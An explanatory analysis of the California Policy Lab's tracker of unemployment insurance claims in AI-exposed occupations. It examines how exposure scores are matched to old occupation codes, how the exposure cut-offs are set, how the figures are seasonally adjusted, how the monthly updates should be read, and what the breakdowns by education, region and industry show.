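A task can have a high label even if nobody uses AI for it. Eloundou and colleagues gave a label of 1 to the task of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed this up, but they found nobody using Claude for it. Legal limits, the need for human checks and incompatible software can all prevent people from using AI for a task.

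Hyman and colleagues concede this and call exposure "an indirect proxy for actual AI use." The observed measure is meant to capture actual use, but Handa and colleagues studied only Claude's free and Pro accounts. They left out business customers, including companies that build Claude into their own products. If Dana's employer, the internet provider in Fresno, had built its billing chatbot on Claude, none of the chatbot's conversations would have counted toward the observed score for customer service. The March 2026 measure does include this kind of use, and it ranks customer service representatives second among all occupations, behind computer programmers.

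Neither score distinguishes between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Handa and colleagues classed 57 percent of conversations as assisting the user, for example by improving a draft together, and 43 percent as doing the task for them. Workers in an occupation with a high observed score may therefore have become more productive and more valuable to employers. Yin and Ogut argue that platform data capture help for current users better than replacement, because workers who have lost their jobs, and the tasks they used to do, may disappear from the data.

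Both measures also cover only language models, though "AI exposure" sounds broader. Heavy truck drivers rank low because a language model can't drive a truck. If self-driving trucks put many of them out of work, their unemployment claims would count as low-exposure and the gap between the groups would narrow. The tracker would then show less sign of AI-related job loss even though such losses were growing.

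### Whether exposure scores predict unemployment

An exposure score may describe tasks accurately but still poorly predict who loses a job. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested this in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, using unemployment insurance records from every US state from 2010 to 2020. For each occupation group, state and month, they calculated the share of the workforce receiving benefits, which they call unemployment risk. They checked how well several earlier exposure scores, including the one from Eloundou and colleagues, accounted for differences in this risk.

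Individually, the scores explained little of the variation in unemployment risk. The best explained 10.7 percent, and Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate of computerization risk, one of the most famous scores, explained about 0.1 percent. The scores were also often inconsistent with one another. On average, one score explained only 11 percent of the variation in another.

The exposure scores did much better together than individually. A model with education, skills, state, year and season explained 57.4 percent of the variation in unemployment risk, and adding all the exposure scores raised this to 75.5 percent. Frank and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a single score "will misrepresent AI's impact on the future of work." The score from Eloundou and colleagues had a slightly negative weight in the combined model, meaning that occupations more exposed to language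 models had lower unemployment risk, other things being equal.

The data behind the negative result end in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT could have displaced any workers, so they can't show whether exposure to language models predicts job losses now. They do show why the level of unemployment claims from exposed occupations is a poor measure of AI displacement. If these occupations had unusually low unemployment for other reasons, AI could raise it noticeably and still leave it below the rate in other occupations. The tracker at least partly avoids this problem by comparing claims over time.

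The gain from combining scores also calls for caution, because Frank and colleagues had data only for broad occupation groups, of which the standard classification has 22. With about a dozen scores to choose from, a model can identify which groups tend to have high unemployment, even if AI has nothing to do with it. Their controls for skills and education reduce this risk but probably don't eliminate it. They also note that their study doesn't establish that AI caused any of the unemployment.

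More recent work suggests the choice of score may matter less for some questions. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, repeated its labor market analysis with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar findings with each. Brookings, in a 2026 review of research on AI and the labor market, judged the study's broad conclusions "generally robust" across measures, with small differences.

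These findings are compatible with those of Frank and colleagues, whose scores go back to 2003 and cover everything from routine manual work to industrial robots. Newer scores that focus on similar kinds of AI are likely to agree more. Even quite different scores would also agree if AI had not yet affected unemployment much, because they would all show roughly no effect. The choice of measure would matter more once many people began losing their jobs to AI, because researchers would then need the scores to identify which occupations were affected.

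## Matching the scores to claims and sorting claims into groups

Both exposure scores describe occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal statistical agencies have had to use since 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. California's claims records use three-digit codes from an older system, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, so the lab has to convert the scores before attaching them to claims. Because the older codes are broad, many claimants get the average score of several occupations rather than the score for their own occupation.

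### A dictionary from 1991

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Status of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the department last updated the dictionary in 1991, has since replaced it with O\*NET and no longer supports it. Every job title in the dictionary has a nine-digit code, but California's records give the tracker only the first three digits, which identify one of the department's 564 occupational groups.

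Much of the content in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991) is older than that edition. The dictionary gives a date for the latest research on each job, and "1977" means that nobody had studied the job since the previous edition. Code 219, the group of office jobs that the lab uses as its example, covers 42 job titles, and 28 of them have that date. Those 28 include a clerk who redeems paper bond coupons and a worker who counts cashed betting tickets at a racetrack.

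The old job descriptions do little harm because the lab doesn't use them. In the dictionary, tax preparers use adding machines, but their exposure score comes from O\*NET's newer list of tasks. The old groupings matter more. The 1991 edition introduced five groups for computer work, including one for systems analysis and programming, so software developers and network technicians have a reasonable place in it, but occupations that appeared later don't. Even in 1991, the U.S. Department of Labor warned that readers might not find job titles that were new or came from recent technological change. A social media manager who files a claim in 2026 must be classified under an older code, perhaps one for advertising or public relations, and gets that code's score.

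### Converting the scores

The lab makes the conversion with a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one system to those of another. O\*NET's *Crosswalk Files* include one for the dictionary. The lab's crosswalk starts from the 2010 version of the SOC. The observed scores already use that version, but the potential scores need an extra step because Eloundou and colleagues used the 2018 version.

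One dictionary code often matches several SOC occupations. The lab averages their scores, giving more weight to occupations that employed more Californians in May 2021:

> S = Σ (Eⱼ ÷ E) × sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the exposure score of occupation j, Eⱼ is the number of people who worked in it in California, and E is the sum of Eⱼ over all the occupations matched to the code. Hyman and colleagues reason that a claimant who picks a code is more likely to come from a large occupation than from a small one.

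The lab chose 2021 employment figures because that was the year before ChatGPT's release. If it used current figures, AI's effect on employment could change the scores that are supposed to measure exposure to AI. For example, if AI eliminated half of all bookkeeping jobs, bookkeepers would get less weight in their code's score, and the code would look less exposed.

Weighting by employment is still imperfect because occupations with frequent layoffs produce more claims than their size suggests. Ideally, the weights would be based on the number of claimants under each code, but the lab can't calculate this because the claims records don't show claimants' SOC occupations.

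### Code 219

The lab uses code 219, "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations," as its worked example. Its table matches the code to 16 SOC occupations, although the accompanying text says 15. The five largest account for 78 percent of the weight.

| Occupation | Potential exposure | California jobs, May 2021 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 0.576 | 274,700 | 20.7% |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 0.182 | 261,130 | 19.7% |
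| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.644 | 172,560 | 13.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.802 | 170,580 | 12.9% |
| Office supervisors | 0.490 | 153,650 | 11.6% |
| Eleven others | 0.608 on average | 292,330 | 22.1% |
| **Whole code** | **0.533** | **1,324,950** | **100%** |

Every claim under code 219 gets a score of 0.533 on the potential measure, which counts as high exposure because the high range starts at 0.49. A bookkeeper and a stock clerk who both file under that code get the same score, although it is far too low for the bookkeeper and far too high for the stock clerk.

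Stock clerks probably shouldn't have a fifth of the weight. The U.S. Department of Labor defined code 219 as a leftover group for record-keeping and payment jobs "not elsewhere classified." It includes a "stock control clerk," who keeps inventory records, but the dictionary has a separate division for production and stock clerks, which covers receiving, storing and shipping goods. The lab's 261,130 stock clerks are everyone the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as "stockers and order fillers" in California. O\*NET OnLine's *Stockers and Order Fillers* describes these workers as handling merchandise and filling shelves or customers' orders. Few of them are likely to look for their job among account-recording occupations.

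Without the stock clerks, the score for code 219 would be about 0.62. Bookkeepers raise the score, but many of them presumably file under code 210, which covers jobs that require knowledge of bookkeeping principles. Dropping only the bookkeepers would lower the score to 0.494, just above the cut-off, and dropping both occupations would give 0.585. Code 219 stays in the high group in all three cases, but its score depends heavily on two occupations that mostly belong elsewhere.

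The same problem probably affects other codes. The lab doesn't split an occupation's workers between the codes that share it, although it does split Claude conversations about shared tasks. Stock clerks count in full under code 219, and presumably under any other code the crosswalk matches them to. A large occupation can therefore dominate codes that few of its workers would choose.

Outdated employment figures affect the scores less. By May 2023, California had 290,400 stockers and order fillers, 11 percent more than two years earlier. Updating only that figure would lower the code's score from 0.533 to 0.526.

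### The cut-offs

The California Policy Lab sorts each claim by its code's score. It gives customer service representatives and software developers as examples of high exposure, and heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants as examples of low exposure. It gives no examples for the moderate group, but stock clerks (0.182) and sports referees (0.313) would belong there on the potential measure if they had their own codes.

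| Measure and group | Score | Share of initial claims, 2023–25 | New claimants with a bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential: high | 0.49 or more | 30.3% | 46% |
| Potential: moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 39.6% | 21% |
| Potential: low | Below 0.12 | 30.2% | 6% |
| Observed: high | 0.107 or more | 38% | 42% |
| Observed: moderate | 0.011 to 0.106 | 49% | 14% |
| Observed: low | Below 0.011 | 13% | 10% |

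The observed scores are apparently percentages of all Claude use, so 0.107 on that scale is not a lower threshold than 0.49. The last column shows that sorting claims by exposure also sorts them by education. Comparing high-exposure with low-exposure claims largely means comparing office workers with manual workers.

### The top 25 percent of what?

The California Policy Lab describes the high group as the top 25 percent and the low group as the bottom 25 percent, but its documents differ on what these are percentages of. Hyman and colleagues refer to the top 25 percent "of all scores" in the main report and "of claims" in the appendix. In its answers to common questions, the lab refers to occupations.

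The shares in the table suggest that the lab probably didn't divide the 2023–25 claims into quarters. If it had, about 25 percent of claims would be in the high group and 25 percent in the low group on each measure. On the observed measure, 38 percent are high and 13 percent are low. Some deviation from 25 percent is expected, because all claims under the same code have the same score and so fall in the same group. But for differences this large, at least 12 percent of all claims would need to share the score at the lower cut-off and another 13 percent the score at the upper one, which is very unlikely with hundreds of codes.

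The lab more likely ranked occupations and counted each one once, whatever its size. More than a quarter of claims can then fall in the high group if highly exposed occupations produce more claims than average. It's unclear whether the lab ranked SOC occupations or dictionary codes. If it took the cut-offs from SOC occupations and applied them to averaged codes, this could help explain why the low group is so small on the observed measure. One heavily exposed occupation can raise a code's average above 0.011 even if people hardly use Claude for the other occupations in that code.

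The number of high-exposure claims depends on the measure. In October 2026, the three-month average was about 49,800 on the potential measure and 64,500 on the observed one, according to the California Policy Lab. The second figure is 30 percent higher because the observed measure puts claims from more occupations in the high group, not because people already use AI for more work than it could do in principle.

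Keeping the cut-offs fixed is the right choice for a tracker. If the lab redrew them every month to put a quarter of claims in the high-exposure group, that group's share would stay the same even during a wave of AI layoffs. But a ranking of occupations always has a top quarter, so "high" only means more exposed than most other occupations.

### Stricter cut-offs

Hyman and colleagues checked whether a narrower definition of high exposure would change the trend. They redefined the high-exposure group on the potential measure as the top 10 percent (scores of at least 0.58), the top 5 percent (0.67) and the top 1 percent (0.89), and compared monthly claims from January 2022 to May 2026. The narrower groups had sharper spikes but followed the same overall trend. They conclude that the trend is "not sensitive to the specific cut-off chosen."

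About three-fifths of the high group have scores between 0.49, the cut-off for the top 25 percent, and 0.58, the cut-off for the top 10 percent. If AI were displacing only the most exposed workers, including these lower scores could hide the effect. In that case, claims in a narrower group should have risen well above the others and stayed there, but the lab checked and found no such change in the overall trend.

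The sharper spikes are harder to interpret. Claims in small groups fluctuate more because one large layoff can visibly change their totals. But if AI were causing the layoffs, claims would also rise most steeply in the most exposed occupations. The lab doesn't try to separate these explanations.

Only nine SOC occupations have potential scores of at least 0.89, among them mathematicians, proofreaders and computer programmers. A code must include at least one of these nine, and little that scores much lower, to reach the top 1 percent, because its score is an average of its occupations' scores.

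The test also doesn't check the conversion, because every version uses the same averaged scores. Averaging can change which group a code falls into. Code 219 scores 0.533, below the 0.58 cut-off for the top 10 percent, but without stock clerks it would score 0.62 and clear the cut-off. The lab didn't test other weights or broader definitions of high exposure, such as the top third, and it reports the stricter cut-offs only for the potential measure.

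### How misclassification affects the comparison

A mistake affects the group totals only if it moves a claim across a cut-off. For example, Dana, the billing agent from Fresno, might file as an "administrative clerk," a job under code 219 whose duties in the dictionary include giving customers information and handling complaints. Administrative clerks and customer service representatives are both in the high group, so her claim would count as high either way.

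Averaging can put workers in the wrong group even when claimants make no mistakes. Suppose half the workers under a code have a score of 0.90 and the other half have 0.05. The average is 0.475, so the lab puts all of them in the moderate group, although none is moderately exposed. If AI then displaced the workers with the 0.90 score, their claims would be counted in the moderate group instead of the high group.

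Like claimants' mistakes in picking an occupation, averaging tends to shrink the measured gap between the groups. In the simplest case, AI raises claims from truly exposed workers by some percentage and leaves all other claims unchanged:

> measured gap = (h − l) × true gap

Here h is the share of the high group's claims that initially came from truly exposed workers, and l is the same share for the low group. With perfect sorting, h is 1 and l is 0, and the tracker shows the whole gap. Suppose instead that h is 0.8 and l is 0.1, and AI raises exposed workers' claims by 20 percent. Claims then rise by 16 percent in the high group and 2 percent in the low group, so the tracker shows a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 20.

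Inaccurate codes make the lack of a statewide surge weaker evidence against an effect, especially a small one. The lab hasn't published an estimate of how many claims are in the wrong group. It could make one by asking a sample of claimants what they did at work and comparing their answers with their codes.

Misclassifying workers can also create a false signal if those workers lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose stock clerks file a fifth of the claims under code 219, and warehouse closures double their claims. Claims under the code would rise by 20 percent, and all of the increase would count as high exposure.

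The tracker's chart of average exposure scores doesn't use the cut-offs, but it still gives every claim under a code the same averaged score. If layoffs under code 219 shifted from stock clerks to bookkeepers, the claimants would be much more exposed to AI, but each would still have a score of 0.533. The dashboard would not change as long as the number of claims under the code stayed the same.

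## The statewide monthly figures and how to read them

Once every claim has an exposure group, the lab counts each group's claims by month. Monthly counts vary a lot, so the charts and most published updates use a *three-month moving average*. The figure for May 2026, for example, averages March, April and May.

Averaging smooths out noise, but it also delays evidence of a real change. Suppose AI causes 3,000 extra high-exposure claims every month, starting in January. The average rises by 1,000 in January and another 1,000 in February, and reflects the full 3,000 only in March. If a large layoff instead adds 3,000 claims in January alone, the average rises by 1,000, stays there through March, and falls by 1,000 in April, even if claims in April are the same as in March.

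### Seasonal adjustment

Some layoffs come at the same time every year, such as at the end of a harvest, the holiday shopping season or the school year. *Seasonal adjustment* removes these regular swings. In the simplest version, a statistician estimates the normal ratio of each month's claims to the yearly average, then divides the month's count by that ratio. If September claims normally run 6 percent below average, the ratio is 0.94, and a September count of 47,000 becomes 47,000 ÷ 0.94 = 50,000.

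The tracker seems to have started without seasonal adjustment. Hyman and colleagues describe the lines in their June charts only as three-month averages. In the appendix, they call claims "highly seasonal" from 2019 through May 2026, which would be an odd description of an adjusted series. The California Policy Lab first mentioned seasonal adjustment in its update on the August data, which came out on 17 September. It first gave adjusted averages two months later, in the October update.

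The lab hasn't explained how it seasonally adjusts its figures, though other publishers often explain their methods. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*, a monthly series on jobs at California's insurance carriers, names the software used (the Census Bureau's X-13ARIMA-SEATS) and states that the bank kept the default settings. Without such a note, nobody outside the lab can reproduce the tracker's adjusted figures.

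The seasonal adjustment method matters more than usual here because of the pandemic. The claims records start in January 2017, so the lab has only about three normal years before the pandemic and fewer than five after it. A program that treated spring 2020 as an ordinary spring would overestimate the normal level of spring claims and adjust the figures for every later spring too low.

### The missing pandemic months

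The charts leave out March 2020 to January 2022 because claims surged so much in those 23 months that every other change would be hard to see on the same scale. The lines resume early in 2022, well before ChatGPT's release that November, so readers can still check whether a difference from 2019 predates the release, but they can't see when during the pandemic it arose.

The lines may also include some pandemic claims. The three-month average for February 2022 includes December 2021 and January 2022, unless the lab restarted the average after the gap. The first two points after the gap are therefore less reliable than the rest.

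### No surge through May 2026, but a higher share

In the June report, Hyman and colleagues found that claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, excluding the omitted months, and did not diverge strongly after ChatGPT's release. High-exposure claims rose in mid-2022 and mid-2023, but the lab considers both rises normal for the season. Results were similar with the observed measure.

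The lab seems to have reached this conclusion by inspecting the charts. Its event studies, which compare two groups month by month, cover only particular regions, industries and education levels, not the state as a whole. Inspecting the charts can rule out a surge but not a small increase.

The shares of claims do show an increase.

| Potential exposure | Share of claims, 2017–19 | Share of claims, 2023–25 | Change in percentage points |
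|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27.8% | 30.3% | +2.5 |
| Moderate | 41.0% | 39.6% | −1.4 |
| Low | 31.1% | 30.2% | −0.9 |

If claims from the other two groups had stayed the same, high-exposure claims would have had to grow by about 13 percent to raise their share by 2.5 points. At the summer 2026 rate, 2.5 percent of all claims is roughly 4,000 a month. The lab's main chart runs from 40,000 to 110,000 claims, so a change of 4,000 would move a line by only about 6 percent of the chart's height.

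Hyman and colleagues state that the increase is not statistically significant, meaning that chance variation could plausibly produce an increase that large. Neither the report nor the appendix shows the test, gives a standard error or p-value for the shares, or explains what kind of variation the lab had in mind.

Whether the rise is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. The records cover everyone who applied, so they have no sampling error of the kind that affects a survey. If the lab had treated each claim as an independent draw anyway, the rise would have been highly significant. Even with only one million claims in each period, fewer than California had, it would have been nearly 40 times its standard error.

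The lab must therefore have used some other test, perhaps one based on how much the share normally varies from month to month or year to year. That would be more sensible, because one recession or one bad year for a large industry can shift thousands of claims at once. In a standard t-test comparing the three yearly shares from 2017–19 with the three from 2023–25, for example, the rise would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level if the yearly shares within each period had a standard deviation above about 1.1 points. But a test with only six data points can easily miss a real increase.

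The share also doesn't account for how many people work in exposed occupations. If employment in those occupations had grown 13 percent faster than in others since 2017–19, the share of claims would have risen by about 2.5 points without any increase in the risk of losing a job.

"No evidence of a surge" is a fair summary of these figures. The lab's heading, "No Evidence of Rising Statewide UI Claims in AI-Exposed Occupations," goes too far, because elsewhere in the report Hyman and colleagues mention a "slight statewide rise," which they trace to larger increases among college graduates, Bay Area residents and technology workers.

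### The monthly updates

The California Policy Lab has published four written updates since the June report. Each compares the newest three-month average of high-exposure claims with the previous one.

| Data month | Release date | Potential exposure | Observed exposure | Seasonally adjusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 24 July | 52,300 | 70,300 | No |
| July | 13 August | 52,300 to 52,800 (+1.0%) | 70,300 to 72,500 (+3.1%) | No |
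| August | 17 September | 52,800 to 52,200 (−1.2%) | 72,500 to 71,800 (−1.0%) | No |
| September | 15 October | 52,200 to 49,900 (−4.4%) | 71,800 to 65,300 (−9.1%) | No |
| October | 12 November | 50,500 to 49,800 (−1.3%) | 65,800 to 64,500 (−2.0%) | Yes |

The percentages are the lab's own, and some differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded averages. The lab's list of past updates has no entry for June, so the June figures in the table come from the July update, which used them as its starting points. They show the level for April to June but not the change since May. The November figures are due on 17 December and the December figures on 14 January 2027.

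Only the September averages are footnoted as not seasonally adjusted. The July and August averages must be unadjusted too, because each update starts from the number where the previous one ended, through to September's unadjusted figures.

The tracker's monthly average of 49,900 high-exposure claims for July to September works out to about 11,500 a week. For comparison, the state processed 43,344 initial claims of all kinds in a sample week in January 2026, according to California EDD's *Employers Added 93,500 Jobs* (2026).

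### Multiplying by three

It's natural to read September's fall of 2,300 as meaning that September had 2,300 fewer claims than August. In fact, the August average covers June, July and August, and the September average covers July, August and September. July and August are in both, so the change depends only on the month that came in and the month that dropped out:

> change in average = (new month − month three months earlier) ÷ 3

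Multiplying the change by three gives the difference between those two months. September's fall of 2,300 means September had about 6,900 fewer high-exposure claims than June, if the lab didn't revise earlier months. Because of rounding, the true difference could be a few hundred higher or lower.

| Update | Months compared | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | July minus April | +1,500 | +6,600 |
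| August | August minus May | −1,800 | −2,100 |
| September | September minus June | −6,900 | −19,500 |
| October (adjusted) | October minus July | −2,100 | −3,900 |

In each of the first three rows, both months had the same number of Saturdays and so the same number of weekly counts, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. October had five Saturdays, but July had four. The figure in the last row also depends on the lab adjusting each month before averaging. If the lab averages first, multiplying by three gives only an approximate answer.

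Averages three months apart are easier to compare because they share no months. The June average covers April to June, and the September average covers July to September. Between the two, total high-exposure claims fell from about 156,900 to 149,700 (4.6 percent) on the potential measure and from about 210,900 to 195,900 (7.1 percent) on the observed measure. These figures are not seasonally adjusted, so some or all of each decline may happen every year.

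### Why claims rose and fell in September

The California Policy Lab's September update reported "a modest increase in seasonally adjusted UI claims" from high-exposure occupations, but then listed falls of 4.4 and 9.1 percent in the unadjusted averages.

Seasonal adjustment alone could explain why the adjusted figure rose while unadjusted claims fell. Suppose claims fell from 52,000 in August to 48,000 in September, but August claims are normally 4 percent above the yearly average and September claims 6 percent below it. The adjusted figures are then 50,000 for August and about 51,100 for September. The adjusted figure rose because claims fell by less than they usually do at that time of year.

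The two statements may also cover different periods. The lab compared adjusted claims with "the prior month" without specifying whether it meant single months or three-month averages. If there were 56,000 claims in June, 51,000 in July, 49,000 in August and 50,000 in September, claims would rise from August to September, but the three-month average would fall from 52,000 to 50,000 because it would no longer include June.

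If the lab did mean three-month averages, the October update implies a strong seasonal effect. It puts September's adjusted average at 50,500 on the potential measure. For that to be an increase, August's adjusted average must have been below 50,500, compared with an unadjusted 52,200. The adjustment would have lowered the August figure by at least 1,700 and raised the September figure by about 600. This is plausible if June is normally a much busier month for claims than September, and high-exposure claims did peak around July in both 2022 and 2023.

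Schools may explain why the observed average fell about twice as steeply as the potential one. In the charts by Hyman and colleagues, education ranks second among industries for its share of high-exposure claims on the observed measure, but tenth on the potential measure. If many school employees file when classes end in June, their claims would raise the observed average in summer and drop out of it in September. The lab hasn't published adjusted figures for August that could confirm this.

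### Why October doesn't continue the series

The last figure in September's update was 49,900 on the potential measure, and the first figure in October's was 50,500, although both cover July to September. The difference of 600 comes from the seasonal adjustment, plus any revisions. On the observed measure, the difference is 500.

Compared on the same basis, high-exposure claims fell by 700 between September and October. The right-hand numbers in the table of updates show a fall of only 100, from 49,900 to 49,800. Over longer periods, comparing those numbers either overstates the fall or produces an error that can't be measured. The apparent drop from 52,800 in July to 49,800 in October is 5.7 percent, but the updates don't show how much of it is seasonal, because the lab hasn't given an adjusted average for July.

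The extra week in October also makes August to October 14 weeks long, compared with 13 for July to September. Even at a steady weekly pace, that would raise an uncorrected average by almost 8 percent. Ordinary seasonal adjustment wouldn't correct for this, because it removes what happens in a typical year. From 2017 to 2025, August to October had 13 Saturdays every year except the pandemic year of 2020.

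Some adjustment programs can correct for calendar effects like this one, and the lab may have used that option. If it didn't, claims per week fell by about 8 percent, even though the reported fall on the potential measure was only 1.3 percent. Either way, there is no sign of a surge in October. The November update will have the opposite problem, because September to November has 13 Saturdays again. An uncorrected average would then fall by about 7 percent even if people kept filing at the same weekly rate.

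### The range of "recent historical fluctuations"

In all four updates, the California Policy Lab describes the latest change as "within the range of recent historical fluctuations" but doesn't define that range. "Recent" could mean the past year or everything since 2022, and the fluctuations could be monthly changes or the highest and lowest levels. It's also unclear whether the lab uses a formal rule, such as a set number of standard deviations, or just looks at the chart.

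Whether a monthly change looks ordinary depends heavily on the period it is compared with. Among people with a bachelor's degree alone, high-exposure claims rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, an average increase of more than 1,100 each month. Compared with 2023, statewide changes of 500 to 700 are clearly ordinary. But if the normal range includes 2023, a fairly serious wave of layoffs could also fall within it.

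Comparing each month only with the one before can also miss a slow increase. If high-exposure claims rose by 1 percent every month, no single update would look unusual, but claims would be almost 13 percent higher after a year. The range of recent values would rise too. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would catch the increase and remove most of the seasonal pattern without special software. The lab's updates don't include this comparison, but the dashboard's data go back far enough for users to make it themselves.

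### The state's unemployment rate

California's unemployment rate fell over the months the updates cover. It was 5.3 percent in May, 5.2 percent in June, and 5.1 percent from July through September, according to California EDD's *News and Announcements*. It fell to 5.0 percent in October, according to Orozco's *Unemployment drops in the Tri-Counties* (2026). The governor's office called this the 11th monthly fall in a row, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026). The published rate contradicts that claim, because it did not change in May or September.

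A falling unemployment rate makes mass displacement by AI less likely, but the rate and the tracker measure different things. The rate comes from a household survey and is the share of people in the labor force who are out of work and looking for a job, however long ago their last one ended. The tracker counts people who have just applied for benefits. Unemployment can fall while layoffs rise, if people find new jobs faster or stop looking. It can also fall while employers cut jobs, as it did in July, when the rate dropped to its lowest level since February 2024 and the state lost 20,500 payroll jobs (California EDD, 2026).

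The unemployment rate is also too broad to show a moderate effect of AI. Suppose AI caused 5,000 extra high-exposure claims a month, about 10 percent more than now, and each claimant stayed unemployed for four months. At any one time, 20,000 more Californians would be out of work. In a labor force of about 19.6 million, that would raise the unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points, the same as the change between September and October.

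The falling rate makes the tracker's updates harder to interpret because they report high-exposure claims alone. When the whole labor market improves, claims from exposed occupations can fall even as those workers do worse than everyone else. For example, if high-exposure claims fall by 2 percent while all claims fall by 6 percent, the high-exposure share rises from 30 percent to 31.3 percent. The written update would report a modest decrease, and a user would have to check the dashboard's chart of shares to see the rise.

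## Comparing workers by education, region and industry

Statewide totals can stay steady while claims rise in one group and fall in another, so Hyman and colleagues split high-exposure claims by education, region, industry, age, gender and race. Their group results run through May 2026. The monthly updates since then have covered only the whole state, but the dashboard has newer group figures.

### Indexing to November 2022

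The groups differ greatly in size, so the lab converts each group's claims to an index that equals 100 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release:

> index = 100 × (claims in the month ÷ claims in November 2022)

Among people with a bachelor's degree, high-exposure claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were about 16,000 in May 2026. The index therefore went from 100 to about 169 and then to 123.

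The lab indexes three-month averages, so the November 2022 value covers September to November. Almost all of this base period came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The February 2023 value is the first to cover only months after the release.

The group charts, like the statewide ones, don't seem to be seasonally adjusted, so part of the 69 percent increase among bachelor's graduates is probably the usual summer rise. The index also doesn't account for growth in the number of graduates who work in exposed occupations.

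### College graduates

Claims from graduates in high-exposure occupations remained above their pre-pandemic level "well into 2025 and 2026," according to Hyman and colleagues. Claims from graduates in low-exposure occupations also rose, but by less, and they fluctuated more because those jobs are more seasonal.

The California Policy Lab's June report attributes the 13,000 and 22,000 figures to people with a bachelor's degree, but its press release attributes them to people with a master's degree or PhD. Route Fifty applies them to college-educated people in general.

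The June report is almost certainly right. From 2023 to 2025, people with a bachelor's degree filed 32.3 percent of new high-exposure claims on the potential measure, and people with a master's or PhD filed 13.7 percent. California had about 52,300 high-exposure claims a month from April to June 2026. If those shares still held, people with a bachelor's degree filed about 16,900 claims a month, close to the lab's 16,000 for May, but people with a master's or PhD filed only about 7,200.

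The extra 3,000 monthly claims in May 2026 are a large increase for bachelor's graduates, but they equal only about 6 percent of the state's high-exposure claims, so they barely show in the statewide chart.

### The Bay Area and technology industries

In the Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed elevated relative to the rest of the state. That figure uses the observed measure, which the lab chose for its main regional chart because it shows regional differences more clearly. The technical appendix repeats the chart with the potential measure.

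"Bay Area" again means only the Bay–Peninsula planning region, which includes Silicon Valley but excludes Alameda and Contra Costa counties. Its claims therefore probably depend more on technology companies than claims in the wider Bay Area do.

The average observed exposure score of Bay Area claimants also rose, but the rise began several months before ChatGPT's release. The score peaked in mid-2023 and was still above its 2019 level in May 2026. Layoffs among computer programmers, who have very high observed exposure scores, could have contributed a lot to the rise.

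Hyman and colleagues also looked at two industries they associate with technology, Information and Professional Services. High-exposure claims in both rose sharply in 2023. Claims stayed elevated in Professional Services, but in Information they later returned to their level from before generative AI, according to the California Policy Lab's press release.

According to the release, this return happened in late 2025, but the note in the June report gives an earlier end date for the industry data. The charts run to May 2026, so the note may be out of date, but the results through mid-2025 are safer to rely on.

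Besides technology companies, Information includes film studios, publishers and telephone companies, and Professional Services includes law and accounting firms. Finance and Insurance has the largest share of claims from high-exposure occupations on both the potential and observed measures. Information ranks eighth of 20 industries on the potential measure and seventh on the observed one. The lab groups finance with "the rest of industries", so its comparisons don't show whether claims also rose in finance.

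The rises in claims among graduates, in the Bay Area and in technology industries overlap, so they are not independent evidence. A programmer with a bachelor's degree who lives in San Jose and files a claim after losing a job at a software company is counted in all three groups. A few thousand such layoffs could produce much of the rise in each. Hyman and colleagues write that future work may look at differences within education, region or industry groups, which would show, for example, whether graduates outside the Bay Area also filed more claims.

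### Age, gender and race

Hyman and colleagues found no large disproportionate increase in high-exposure claims by age, gender, race or ethnicity. Claims rose about equally in all the age groups on the chart, which leaves out the youngest workers.

High-exposure claims from men and women also rose together and peaked in July 2023. Both then fell back toward their earlier level on the potential measure, and women's claims fell slightly more.

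Asian claimants were a partial exception. Their claims from occupations with high potential AI exposure rose by more than 25 percent through July 2023 and remained elevated through May 2026. They differed less from other groups when exposure was measured by observed AI use. Claims from Asian workers in low-exposure occupations were also elevated, though by less, which suggests that AI exposure can't explain the whole increase.

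Hyman and colleagues describe the rise among Asian claimants as a reversal of an earlier pattern, because their claims had been lower before November 2022 than in that month. It may not have been a reversal, because a steady rise in claims from early 2022 to mid-2023 would also have put the index below 100 before November 2022 and above 100 afterward.

### The event-study equation

The lab's event studies compare groups more directly, by measuring how far two of them have diverged since November 2022. The technical appendix describes a regression model with one term for each month. In symbols, it is:

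> Yᵢₜ = a + b × Dᵢ + γₜ + βₜ × Dᵢ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the claims index of group i in month t.
- Dᵢ is 1 for the group of interest, which the lab calls the "treatment" group, and 0 for the comparison group.
- a is the comparison group's index in November 2022, and b is the difference between the two groups in that month.
- γₜ is the comparison group's change since November 2022.
- βₜ is how much more the group of interest has changed.
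- εᵢₜ is the error, or whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

November 2022 is the "omitted month," so γ and β are both zero there. Since both indexes equal 100 in that month, a must be 100 and b must be 0. In any other month, the comparison group's index is 100 + γₜ, and the index of the group of interest is 100 + γₜ + βₜ. Subtracting one from the other leaves βₜ:

> βₜ = (index of group of interest − 100) − (index of comparison group − 100)

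Here is an example for bachelor's graduates. The high-exposure figures are the lab's, and the low-exposure figures are invented.

| Claims per month | November 2022 | May 2026 | Index in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 13,000 | 16,000 | 123 |
| Low exposure (invented) | 2,500 | 2,700 | 108 |

High-exposure claims grew by 23 percent and low-exposure claims by 8 percent, so β for May 2026 is 15 percentage points. If high-exposure claims had also grown by 8 percent, there would have been 14,040. The 15-point gap therefore represents about 1,960 extra claims that month.

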